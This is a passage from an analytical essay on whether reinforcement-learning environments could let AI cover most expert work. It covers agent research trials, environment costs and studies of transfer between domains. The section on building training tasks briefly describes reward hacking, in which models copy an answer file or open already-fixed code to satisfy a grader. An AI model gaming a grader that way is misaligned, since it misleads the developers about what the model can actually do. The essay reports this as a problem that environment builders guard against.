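Research comes closer to extending the practice, since its purpose is to find out something nobody knows yet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables no longer resembles its training data.

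The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' two papers as conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, one received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the colleagues the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The team was also impressed by the agents' reading of the literature, and found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to its own early ideas.

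The agents ran into trouble when they had to decide what their results meant. They tested promising hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect changed data, then concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

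The agent's own reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, had raised much the same objection. In about fifteen rounds of review, these reviewers never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but did not start over with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on changed data with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. This agent did better in that it found a real dataset to work with. But it spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. Kirgis and colleagues say that it reproduced nearly all the earlier failures.

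Two research questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own approach and may have preferred it. Several members of the team acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited that model's abilities in AI research. Acceptance at NeurIPS is also a high and somewhat arbitrary standard. When the conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The AI's papers were not borderline, however, and the main objections were to the agents' reasoning and choice of data.

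### How much of expert work recurs

GDPval offers some support for premise 1 of the argument for coverage, that most paid expert work consists of kinds of problem that recur. Professionals in 44 very different occupations could match their tasks to entries in a government list, and others in the same occupation recognised the tasks as typical. But Patwardhan and colleagues chose tasks that a person could describe completely in advance, and these may recur more often than the work they left out.

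Brand and Burnham expect people to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking as models take over such tasks. If so, the work left to people will look less and less like the work models can do well. Premise 1 could then be true of most of the hours experts work today, while the remaining hours still require a human expert.

This remaining work may still involve recurring problems. Kirgis's agents made similar mistakes on two unrelated research questions, and a different model made most of them again. Deciding when to give up on an approach may be one such problem, even if each research question comes up only once. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to quick progress through reinforcement learning. They don't know whether theirs was reliable, because it rejected every draft and was never tested on a good paper. Premise 1 may therefore hold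 for more of expert work than its variety suggests, but developers would still need a way to grade decisions about when to give up before they could train a model to make them.

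## Turning paid work into training data

A model that learned invoicing by trial and error in a real company might send many wrong invoices before it sent a correct one, so developers build RL environments for it to practise in. Premise 2 of the argument for coverage depends on how many environments they need and what each one costs. Companies keep most of this information secret, but Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from environment companies and AI developers for Epoch AI and published their findings in January 2026.

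### From a spreadsheet to a training task

One of their examples is an everyday job for an analyst, turning a long list of sales into a table of revenue by region. To make training data out of it, a team goes through roughly these steps:

1. Engineers write a copy of Excel with realistic functions, so that thousands of attempts can start from exactly the same spreadsheet.
2. Someone who knows the work writes the task, which consists of the list of sales and an instruction to the model.
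3. The team builds a grader, which here compares the model's table with a correct one.
4. The team looks for ways to satisfy the grader without doing the task, and closes them.
5. A model attempts the task many times, and the team adjusts the difficulty according to how often it succeeds.

Step 4 guards against reward hacking, or earning the reward by a trick. In the spreadsheet task, a model might find the file with the correct table and copy it. In some programming tasks, models have opened a later version of the code in which the programmers had already fixed the bug. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to such tricks as the most important mark of quality, and one founder said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve.

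Step 5 is necessary because the usual training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. Buyers often ask for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds with probability *p* has at least one success in *n* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts and 92% in 128. With *p* = 0.1%, it is only 6% in 64 attempts, so a task that the model can occasionally do would usually look impossible. To check that such a task has a solution, the team can ask a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer. A developer may also drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Each task is therefore useful for only part of a model's progress, and developers need a supply of harder ones.

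Unlike a table of revenue, a slide presentation has no correct answer. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how companies that sell environments hire management consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good presentation. The grader then scores each attempt against the rubric.

### What an environment costs

Several interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, a complex programming task can cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. If a developer used each copy for 300 tasks, the website copy would add about $67 to the cost of each task, and the Slack copy about $1,000.

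Office work, including expense reports, slides and customer records, has become one of the main areas of growth in AI training. Programming environments have also become more like real jobs, with a code editor and a list of issues to work through. At Scale AI, which supplies training data, reinforcement learning grew from probably less than a quarter of the training work to more than half in about six months, according to *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026).

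Finding experts is apparently easier than checking their work. Managers have to make sure that contractors aren't using a language model to write the tasks, and that the copied software works. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many environments were useless because they were built on buggy websites. Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing power to train on a single task, so a developer who saves $500 by buying a badly made task may waste several times that amount training on it.

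The money involved has grown quickly. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Mercor, which hires professionals to write tasks and judge models' answers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from AI model developers, according to The Information, as cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). In November, Mercor announced that it had raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that every job in the economy will need its own AI agents. ChinaTalk estimates that American data companies also sell roughly $500 million of data to Chinese developers, though environments are only part of that.

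Computing power still costs far more. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, including at least $5.9 billion for training, research and the company's own use of its models. All AI developers together paid Mercor less than a tenth of that $5.9 billion in the same six months.

### An estimate for the whole economy

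The US government's O*NET database describes the country's occupations in about 19,000 task statements. One of the statements for lawyers, for example, is about predicting how a case will turn out from earlier cases. If developers built 1,000 training tasks for each statement and paid $1,000 for each task, they would spend

19,000 × 1,000 × $1,000 = $19 billion

Barber and Denain mention that OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development in 2026 is also about $19 billion. Workers in the 44 occupations in GDPval earn about $3 trillion a year in total, so $19 billion is less than 1% of their annual wages. At that price, premise 2 looks easy to satisfy.

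The price of a task is fairly well known, but the figure of 1,000 tasks per statement is only an assumption.

| Training tasks per statement | At $200 each | At $1,000 each | At $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.4 billion | $1.9 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 1,000 | $3.8 billion | $19 billion | $38 billion |
| 10,000 | $38 billion | $190 billion | $380 billion |
| 100,000 | $380 billion | $1.9 trillion | $3.8 trillion |

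The number of tasks needed for each statement depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common kinds of case to the rarest. If there are a million kinds and one example is enough to cover each, every tenfold increase in spending adds only 16 percentage points of coverage when frequency is proportional to 1/rank. When frequency is proportional to 1/rank² instead, a hundred examples per statement are nearly enough, and the total cost for the whole economy is under $2 billion. Fewer tasks are also needed if training on one statement helps with others.

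Training on 19 million tasks would cost an additional $46 billion or so in computing power, at Mechanize's figure of $2,400 per task. This is more than twice as much as the tasks themselves would cost.

Writing 19 million tasks would take about 42,000 people working full-time for a year. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so the price of a $1,000 task would cover about four and a half hours from someone who charges $150 an hour, as OpenAI's bankers do. All 19 million would then take about 84 million hours. Although 42,000 people is a small share of the world's professionals, somebody would also have to check the tasks, which the companies already find difficult.

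The estimate is flawed because many O*NET statements describe physical work, such as fitting pipes or lifting patients, that copies of office programs can't reproduce. Others describe work that leaves nothing for a grader to check.

### How far better environments could take models

Mechanize expects much more careful work than the price of $1,000 suggests. In *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025), its founders argue that developers can no longer rely on contractors who do small, separate tasks. Models now struggle with long projects, and specialists have the knowledge that would help them. Mechanize wants these specialists to work full-time for months on each environment. An environment for legal work would have to test whether a model can construct arguments, put information in context and win in court.

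This could greatly raise the price of an environment without raising the price of a task. A specialist who earns $200,000 a year and spends three months on an environment costs $50,000 in salary. If the environment contains only one long project, that is fifty times our assumed price for a task. If the specialist can vary the project in a hundred ways, each version costs $500.

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to sell training data, thinks that language models generalise poorly because they have so little data on most valuable skills. He expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion collecting training data, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. At $1,000 per task, $100 billion would pay for about 5,300 tasks for every O*NET statement. Like Mechanize, Ho has a financial interest in such spending, but he also doubts that most work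 fits into an environment with a grader.

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt argued that replacing developers' early, poor environments with good ones would not cause the sudden jump in ability that some people expected. He thinks better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements will mostly keep progress on its existing trend. The trend is the sum of many such advances, though to people inside a company each one looks big enough to break it.

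Greenblatt accepts that developers can afford good environments. He calculated that $1 billion would buy a million of them at $1,000 each, and he expected developers to make many similar ones in a batch. His argument therefore counts against a sudden arrival of expert-level AI but not against the coverage thesis, since steady progress could also cover most work eventually.

AI might speed this up by building the environments itself. In 2025, Greenblatt guessed that engineers needed a few days to build a good new class of environment, and that models would take about three years to become able to do this reliably. He expected models to help people build environments well before then, and the effect to be gradual. ChinaTalk already suggests that a developer who waits long enough might as well have GPT-6 Astra produce an environment for making slides. An AI builder could make tasks much cheaper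 to produce, but it would still have to distinguish good work from bad in a field it hasn't yet mastered.

### An experiment on data and algorithms

Beren Millidge claimed that better data explains much of recent progress. He suggested testing this by training old and new types of model on old and new data and comparing the results, and said he would bet that the data matters more.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, reports an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one public collection of text and one published method of building and training a model, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. They trained models with different combinations of method and text, using up to 10¹⁹ calculations per model, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

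To compare improvements, they asked how much less computation a model needed to reach the same score:

multiplier = computation needed with the old version / computation needed with the new version

The newest text had a multiplier of 12.0 over the text from 2019, so a developer who switched to it but kept the old method could reach the old score with a twelfth of the computation. The newest method had a multiplier of 3.7.

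When the researchers measured both changes together, they found a gain of 1.57 times per year, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give about 44 times (12.0 × 3.7), so the two evidently overlap in part on this measure, although their effects on the benchmark scores were mostly additive.

The Pile is a collection drawn from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents and computer code. On a test of questions in ordinary English, it did worse than the much narrower collection from 2019, which contained web pages that Reddit users had recommended, although the estimate for the Pile was partly an extrapolation. The researchers suggest that court opinions and code helped little on this test. Broad data may therefore be of little use on a test that samples only one part of it.

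The experiment used at most a millionth of the computation that leading developers use for one model. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful selection may help them more than it helps large ones. A test on small models also misses much of the benefit of new methods, which have mattered largely because they made very large training runs possible.

It also covered only pretraining. Most of the improvement in data came from choosing better pages from the same web, whereas the three-step pipeline relies on paying experts to create new data. So the result supports Millidge's account of how models improved, but we can't use it to estimate how much the next thousand valuations from the bankers would improve a model.

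### Expert systems and Cyc

Millidge compared buying expert data to building the expert systems of the 1980s. Programmers built those systems by interviewing specialists and writing down what they learned as rules, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, consider that disease". Today specialists supply worked examples, and the model learns the skill by training on them. Millidge saw the need for so much labour as a reason to expect human-level AI to take longer.

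Some expert systems worked well. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend treatments for infections. In a blind comparison on meningitis cases, specialists rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's doctors. The computer manufacturer DEC used another system, XCON, to work out which parts a customer's order required, and credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. But DEC's products kept changing, so its staff had to keep rewriting the rules, which eventually numbered in the thousands. Around 1990, many companies gave up on expert systems because they were expensive to maintain and failed on cases that nobody had foreseen.

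Douglas Lenat thought such systems failed on unfamiliar cases because they knew too little about everything else. In 1987, he and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, conjectured, in Varoquaux's summary, that a system that accumulates knowledge can solve new tasks with less learning. Their conjecture is close to the escape-velocity argument.

Lenat had already begun to test the idea in 1984 with a project called Cyc. His staff wrote down common sense by hand in a logical language, including facts so obvious that no encyclopaedia mentions them, such as that dead people stay dead. Lenat hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn mainly by reading. The project continued for the rest of his life and accumulated millions of statements. It found some customers in business and government, but it never became able to learn on its own as he had hoped it would.

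The comparison with expert systems is accurate in economic terms. In both cases, people have to identify what is missing, pay a specialist to provide it, and repeat this whenever the work changes. A copy of Slack used for training needs continual updates, as XCON did.

The comparison is weaker for learning. A rule in an expert system did only what the programmer had written, while a network can find its own method from examples, as the small networks did with addition on a clock. The expert doesn't have to explain the skill either. A banker can reject a valuation without being able to say why it looks wrong, and the grader can use that verdict. Language models also start with much of the everyday knowledge that Cyc's staff had to type in. Cyc's failure is therefore good evidence that broad knowledge isn't enough for a system that can use it only through logical rules, but much weaker evidence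 about a network that changes with each example.

Millidge himself doesn't treat the comparison as decisive. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he described a future in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a training environment, but a gap between simulation and reality blocks progress on everything else. He thought this unlikely because models already generalise somewhat from reinforcement learning.

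### Work that developers can't replay

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that RLVR needs both a grader and a "grindable" domain, meaning one where a model can attempt the same problem many times from the same starting point. In programming, a thousand copies of a model can each work on an identical copy of the code. If one succeeds, training can reinforce what it did differently from the rest. Patel thinks models need these repeated attempts because they learn so little from each one.

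He developed the idea to explain why models had improved so slowly at operating ordinary websites and programs. These tasks are easy to check, since an order either arrives or doesn't. But a developer can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout on Amazon, which blocks most AI agents and has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool. The alternative is to copy the website, which SemiAnalysis describes as slow, routine engineering that AI companies largely outsource. Patel acknowledges other possible causes, such as a shortage of good visual data. If he is right about the main cause, the obstacle is mostly the cost of making these copies, which will fall as AI gets better at copying software.

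Court cases are a harder test. A verdict is a clear result, but it may come years after the lawyer's decisions, and nobody can rerun the same trial with a different opening argument. Suppose a new strategy raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level would require about 1,560 comparable cases with each strategy. A developer could run that many simulated trials in a day, but no law firm has that many comparable real cases.

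Past cases are less useful for training than one might expect, given how many there are. Each records what happened after one set of arguments, and as Ho points out, even a good record of an expert's choices doesn't show how the alternatives would have turned out. Developers can still train a model on parts of the work, such as finding precedents or drafting a contract, and have lawyers grade the results. Those parts account for many of the hours that lawyers bill, but they don't include judging which argument will persuade a particular jury.

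Running a business adds another difficulty, because other people react to what the business does. If a shop lowers its prices, its competitors may lower theirs, and next year's customers will remember this year's service. A developer could let a model run a thousand shops in a simulated market, but would first have to specify how customers and competitors behave, and the model would learn any mistakes in that specification along with the rest. The developer would need to know a good deal about the market's general rules before creating the practice problems, so coverage would only move the work of finding those rules from the model to the developer.

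### Local knowledge and changing work

Environments can capture some of what specialists know but have never put into words. It is harder to capture knowledge of a particular workplace, such as which colleague can approve an exception or why one region's sales figures are always late. Patel stresses that this knowledge differs between companies and won't fit into one shared training run.

Foody proposes that companies train their own models, starting from one with publicly available weights. At $1,000 per task, a thousand tasks would cost $1 million, which a large bank could easily afford but a dentist couldn't. Patel would rather have models learn from the work they do after release than rely on covering enough solved problems beforehand.

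Work also changes while developers are collecting examples of it. If a share *d* of the work changes every year, and it takes *L* years to collect new examples, train on them and release the model, then about

1 − (1 − *d*)^*L*

of the work will be new to the model on the day of its release. For nine months of delay and work that changes by 5% a year, this is about 4%. For work that changes by 20% a year, it is 15%, and it keeps growing until the next model arrives. Replacing a fifth of the $19 billion collection would also cost $3.8 billion every year.

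A change does much less harm when it is written down. When a government alters a tax rate, someone can put the new rate into the prompt, and the model needs no new examples to use it. But bankers may know for months that investors have stopped paying high prices for unprofitable software companies before anyone writes a guide to valuing them under the new conditions. Until then, the training examples will still contain the old prices.

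## Whether training in one domain improves others

The $19 billion estimate for the whole US economy is based on a thousand training tasks for each of O*NET's 19,000 task statements. Developers would need all of these tasks only if there were no transfer, meaning that training on some kinds of problem didn't improve a model on others. In that case, they would also have to build tasks for every new job as it appeared. If training on a tenth of the statements brought a model to expert level on the rest, developers would need to spend only $1.9 billion. Training in one domain can also make a model worse in another, which is called negative transfer.

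To compare experiments, we can divide one gain by another:

transfer ratio = average gain outside the training domain / gain inside it

If the ratio is near 1, training on a sample of domains would be enough, and if it is near 0, each domain needs its own training. The ratio is only a rough guide, because ten points may be much harder to gain on one test than on another.

If training in one domain greatly improved performance in others, AI would need fewer solved problems to cover them all. But this would also cast doubt on the claim that AI can do without general rules. If practice at valuing companies made a model better at tax law, the model would have learned something common to both, and that might be a general rule.

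### Training on mathematics alone

Developers have used mathematics for RLVR more than almost any other subject, so it is a natural place to look for transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other subjects.

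These models differed in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. The table shows average scores on four tests of each type.

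| Tests | Before training | After fine-tuning on solutions | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The two methods had similar effects on mathematics but opposite effects on conversation and instructions. The second row probably overstates transfer. The score on the planning test rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with reinforcement learning and to 68.6 with fine-tuning, but a model straight from pretraining often fails to answer in the format a test requires, and learning that format may explain much of the increase. On the other three tests in the row, reinforcement learning raised the average by 9.5 points and fine-tuning by less than one.

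To find the cause, Huan's team measured how much training had changed each model. When asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned model departed from the original model's ranking of tokens in 158 places, while the other model did so in only 14. Many of the fine-tuned model's new words, such as "Hmm" and "Wait", belong in a worked solution.

The version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 explains this more precisely. Transfer depended mainly on whether training was on-policy, meaning the model learned from text it had written itself. It didn't matter whether the signal came from rewards or supervised learning. The model is already fairly likely to produce its own attempts, so reinforcing the good ones requires smaller changes to its weights than copying somebody else's style.

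Training a model to copy the bankers' spreadsheets may damage its other skills. The risk seems smaller if the developer uses the spreadsheets only to check the model's own attempts.

Training on mathematics may also transfer unusually well. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that it improved performance in every other domain tested, most of all in general reasoning, which rose by 25.9 points. Training in the other domains did little or nothing for mathematics, or made it worse. SQL, a language for querying databases, was the most isolated domain. General reasoning improved whichever domain was used for training, so transfer from one domain to another is weak evidence of transfer in the opposite direction.

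Developers could use this unevenness. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes a training schedule that estimates whether practice in one domain would also help the others, based on the direction in which training in each domain changes the model's weights. A schedule based only on how fast a model is learning might spend too long on a domain where the model improves quickly but the gains don't carry over to other domains. The three-step pipeline has the same weakness if its operators choose skills only by their market value.

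### Eighteen models outside their own subjects

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared 18 open-weight models trained by reinforcement learning with the same models before that training, using 16 tests of mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which included law, finance and medicine. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the domains used for training and lowered it by 3.2 points elsewhere.

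Individual models differed widely from these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse even in their own domains, so some of the training hadn't worked well. Results also varied among three models from one family that had learned programming by the same method. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 6 points on code and gained almost 3 elsewhere. The 7-billion model gained 30 points on code but lost 23 elsewhere, and the 14-billion model gained about 25 on code and 24 elsewhere.

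For a cleaner comparison, Hu's team trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics but lost 1.8 elsewhere, because its losses on the knowledge-intensive tests outweighed its gains in code. The copy trained on code also got worse at the knowledge-intensive tests. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive problems improved significantly in mathematics but got worse at the knowledge-intensive tests.

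Hu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the reasoning. Proofs and programs both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question may require weighing loosely connected statements and judging what they imply. I think missing facts matter at least as much. Practicing algebra can make a model more careful, but the model can't learn from it which drugs interact.

Some of the evidence also looks unreliable. After one developer trained a model on financial questions, the model's score on a medical test fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. The answers to that test are yes, no or maybe, so random guesses would score about 33%. The model was probably failing to answer in the required form both before and after the training.

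The pessimistic result did not hold for every model either. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere. They emphasise that the gap between mathematics and the other domains was about five points with both models. But for the coverage thesis, it matters a great deal whether skills outside the training improve slowly or decline.

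### Agents that move to a new environment

A model that acts as an agent has more to adapt to when the work changes, because the new environment may also present information differently and accept different commands. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. The environments were an online shop, a search engine for trivia questions, a crafting game, a simulated household, and BabyAI, a grid where an agent follows simple instructions.

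The models generalised well within an environment. After training only on the shop's easier tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate on the harder ones rose from 17% to 78%. This supports premise 3, that a model trained on a kind of problem can solve new instances of it, and even harder ones. The gains were much smaller across environments. The same model improved by an average of about 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others, a transfer ratio of 0.08.

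The average includes one case of strong transfer. Training on trivia questions with the search engine raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the shopping task from 29 to 47. The untrained model tended to paste a customer's whole request into the search box. After training, it searched for the important details and was better at picking them out of the results, skills that both tasks require.

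It also includes a clear case of negative transfer. After training in BabyAI, the same model's score in the shop fell from 29 to 10. Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI, unlike the shop, provides at every step, and could no longer choose valid actions without it. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because BabyAI training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score in the shop from 15 to 28.

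*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined which training environments do the least harm to other skills. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B in an online shop, a household, a science laboratory or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the model became less successful in an environment it had not trained in. When the team reports better generalisation, it therefore mostly means a smaller loss.

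The losses tended to be smaller after training in environments that gave the agent a lot of information to read and required long plans. Realism mattered less. For example, success in the laboratory fell from 18% to 13% after training on Sokoban, but to 10% after training in the household, even though the household and the laboratory involve similar actions. With only four environments, many other differences could explain this pattern, so the team tested the effect of information directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent read in half of its attempts, such as a description of a household monitor showing a shopping page. A model trained in the shop with this added text had a 26% success rate in the household, compared with 17% when trained without it and 22% before training.

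Having the model reason in writing before each action also helped. A version trained in the household without this reasoning succeeded at only 1% of the shopping tasks, compared with 30.5% for a version trained with it. Both versions had done well in the household, so a test there would hardly have revealed the difference.

In one of Liu's experiments, fine-tuning models on three domains made those domains harder to forget but a fourth easier to forget. Before the reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned some models on examples from the shop, the household and the laboratory, but not from Sokoban. Training on Sokoban then reduced success in the shop by 11%, compared with 56% without the fine-tuning. But training in the shop reduced the fine-tuned model's success at Sokoban by 36%, when it had barely affected the model without fine-tuning.

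### From office work to software

The most encouraging results come from larger models. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 customer-support tasks at a simulated computer-parts seller with its own orders, warranties and policies. Success on unseen tasks from the same simulation rose from 25% to 37%.

The model also improved by 2.0 to 7.4 points on four outside tests. One of them, Toolathlon, includes tasks very different from customer support, such as managing servers and marking students' assignments. The model's success rate on Toolathlon rose from 18.8% to 25.6%, and the share of tasks it completed in all three attempts rose from 9.3% to 17.6%.

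A second experiment tested whether training on office work improves programming. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, documents and similar office work. None involved software engineering, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in real software projects, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It also improved by 2.8 points on a test of difficult command-line work.

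The researchers compared the model's work before and after training. On 731 programming tasks, the share of attempts in which it ran formal tests rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, and the average number of lines of code it added per attempt fell from 416 to 112. On one office task, the original model calculated a shop's conversion rate by dividing clicks by page views, which was the wrong way round for that data, and accepted results above 100%. The trained model first worked out the order of events, then divided page views by clicks.

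Checking one's work is useful in both spreadsheets and programs, so it makes sense that the habit would transfer. But the model didn't learn any new facts about software from the calendars, and checking helps only if the model can recognize a correct result.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these gains. The office work in the second experiment involved using the command line, which programmers also use. Before reinforcement learning, the model copied 3,000 successful attempts by Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, and may have learned some of Kimi's programming methods as well as its handling of spreadsheets. The team didn't test the two stages separately and ran the full training only once. The researchers in both experiments work for Surge AI, which builds training environments and benefits if buyers believe that such training has wide effects.

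Other groups have found transfer between kinds of computer work too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that learn to predict how an environment will respond to an agent's action. Training one of them only on responses from the command line raised its command-line score by 14.2 points, and its scores for software engineering, web search and other tools by 11.5, 11.8 and 5.0 points. The researchers conclude that the model learned how environments respond in general, for example how errors spread. That may be right, but some of the early improvement may have come from learning what the task was, since the gains appeared within the first ten training steps and this model had no previous training in such predictions.

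*CrossEnv* (2026) describes training on tasks that each involve several environments. This training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 1.7 to 10.8 on an outside test of planning, and from 7.0 to 14.0 on one of coordinating services such as deliveries and travel. The model remained far behind Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger model, which scored 70.0 and 47.0 on the same tests.

### Why the results disagree

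The table compares the main experiments. Gains are in percentage points, and each average outside the training covers all the other tests reported for that experiment.

| Experiment | Parameters | Trained on | Gain inside | Average gain outside | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Mathematics | 3.1 | −1.8 | −0.58 |
| Xi and colleagues | 7 billion | One of five environments | 41.5 | 3.4 | 0.08 |
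| Liu and colleagues | 8 billion | One of four environments | 36.0 | −6.1 | −0.17 |
| Huan and colleagues | 14 billion | Mathematics | 26.1 | 14.2 | 0.54 |
| Mehta and colleagues | 122 billion | Office work | 17.5 | 5.4 | 0.31 |
| Mehta and colleagues | 357 billion | Customer support | 11.4 | 5.2 | 0.45 |

Transfer may grow with model size, but these results don't show that it does. The two largest models were tested mostly on work that resembles their training, such as calling tools and following a company's policies, while the smaller agents had to move between a household and a web shop. Hu and colleagues found that, within families of models, gains in the training domain grew more with size than gains elsewhere. Xi's two models had almost the same average gain in unfamiliar environments.

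The two mathematics experiments probably got different results partly because their models had different prior training. Huan's model came straight from pretraining, so any practice at answering questions could help it on many tests. Hu's 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason by training on the outputs of a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so it had less of this general skill left to gain. Current frontier models are more like Hu's. Their developers have spent years training them to check their work and use tools, so they may already have the transferable habits that are easiest to learn.

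The training method also seems to affect transfer. On-policy training, in which a model learns from its own attempts, isn't enough to ensure it, since Liu's models were trained this way and still got worse in other domains. Copying another model isn't always harmful either. Mehta's office model began by copying Kimi, but its training adjusted only a small set of added weights, which tends to preserve existing skills, and reinforcement learning followed.

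Skills shared between domains best explain these results. Search skills helped in the shop, exact reasoning helped with both proofs and programs, and checking helped almost everywhere. A developer who covered a few varied domains might therefore teach most of the working habits that experts share. But the developer would still have to train the model on the tax rates, precedents and industry customs that make up much of a professional's training, or let the model look them up.

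The losses seen in these small models probably overstate how much frontier models would lose. No leading developer trains a model only on a simulated household, and training on several domains can prevent much of the forgetting. When Xi and colleagues trained a model first in the shop and then in the crafting game, its shop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Larger models also keep more of what they have learned while they train on something else, as the experiments with invented tasks showed. The small models' gains may also overstate how much frontier models would gain, because a model that fails at most tasks can improve by fixing simple mistakes that stronger models no longer make. For frontier models, outsiders mostly have to rely on indirect evidence.

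### Why benchmark scores rise together

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured how closely scores on different benchmarks rise together across about a hundred public models. They found that a single number per model accounted for most of the differences in its scores on standard benchmarks, and that three numbers accounted for nearly all of them. In simplified form, the score of model *i* on benchmark *j* is

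*s*ᵢⱼ ≈ *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*g*ᵢ

where *a*ⱼ reflects how easy the benchmark is, *b*ⱼ is how strongly it depends on the common factor, and *g*ᵢ is the model's level on that factor.

The same equation allows two readings of *g*. It could be general ability, by analogy with the general factor in human intelligence tests, in which case a better learner gets better at everything, including work for which nobody has bought training data. On Cunningham's reading, *g* measures a developer's coverage of the areas that all the large companies try to cover, and learning one skill need not improve any other.

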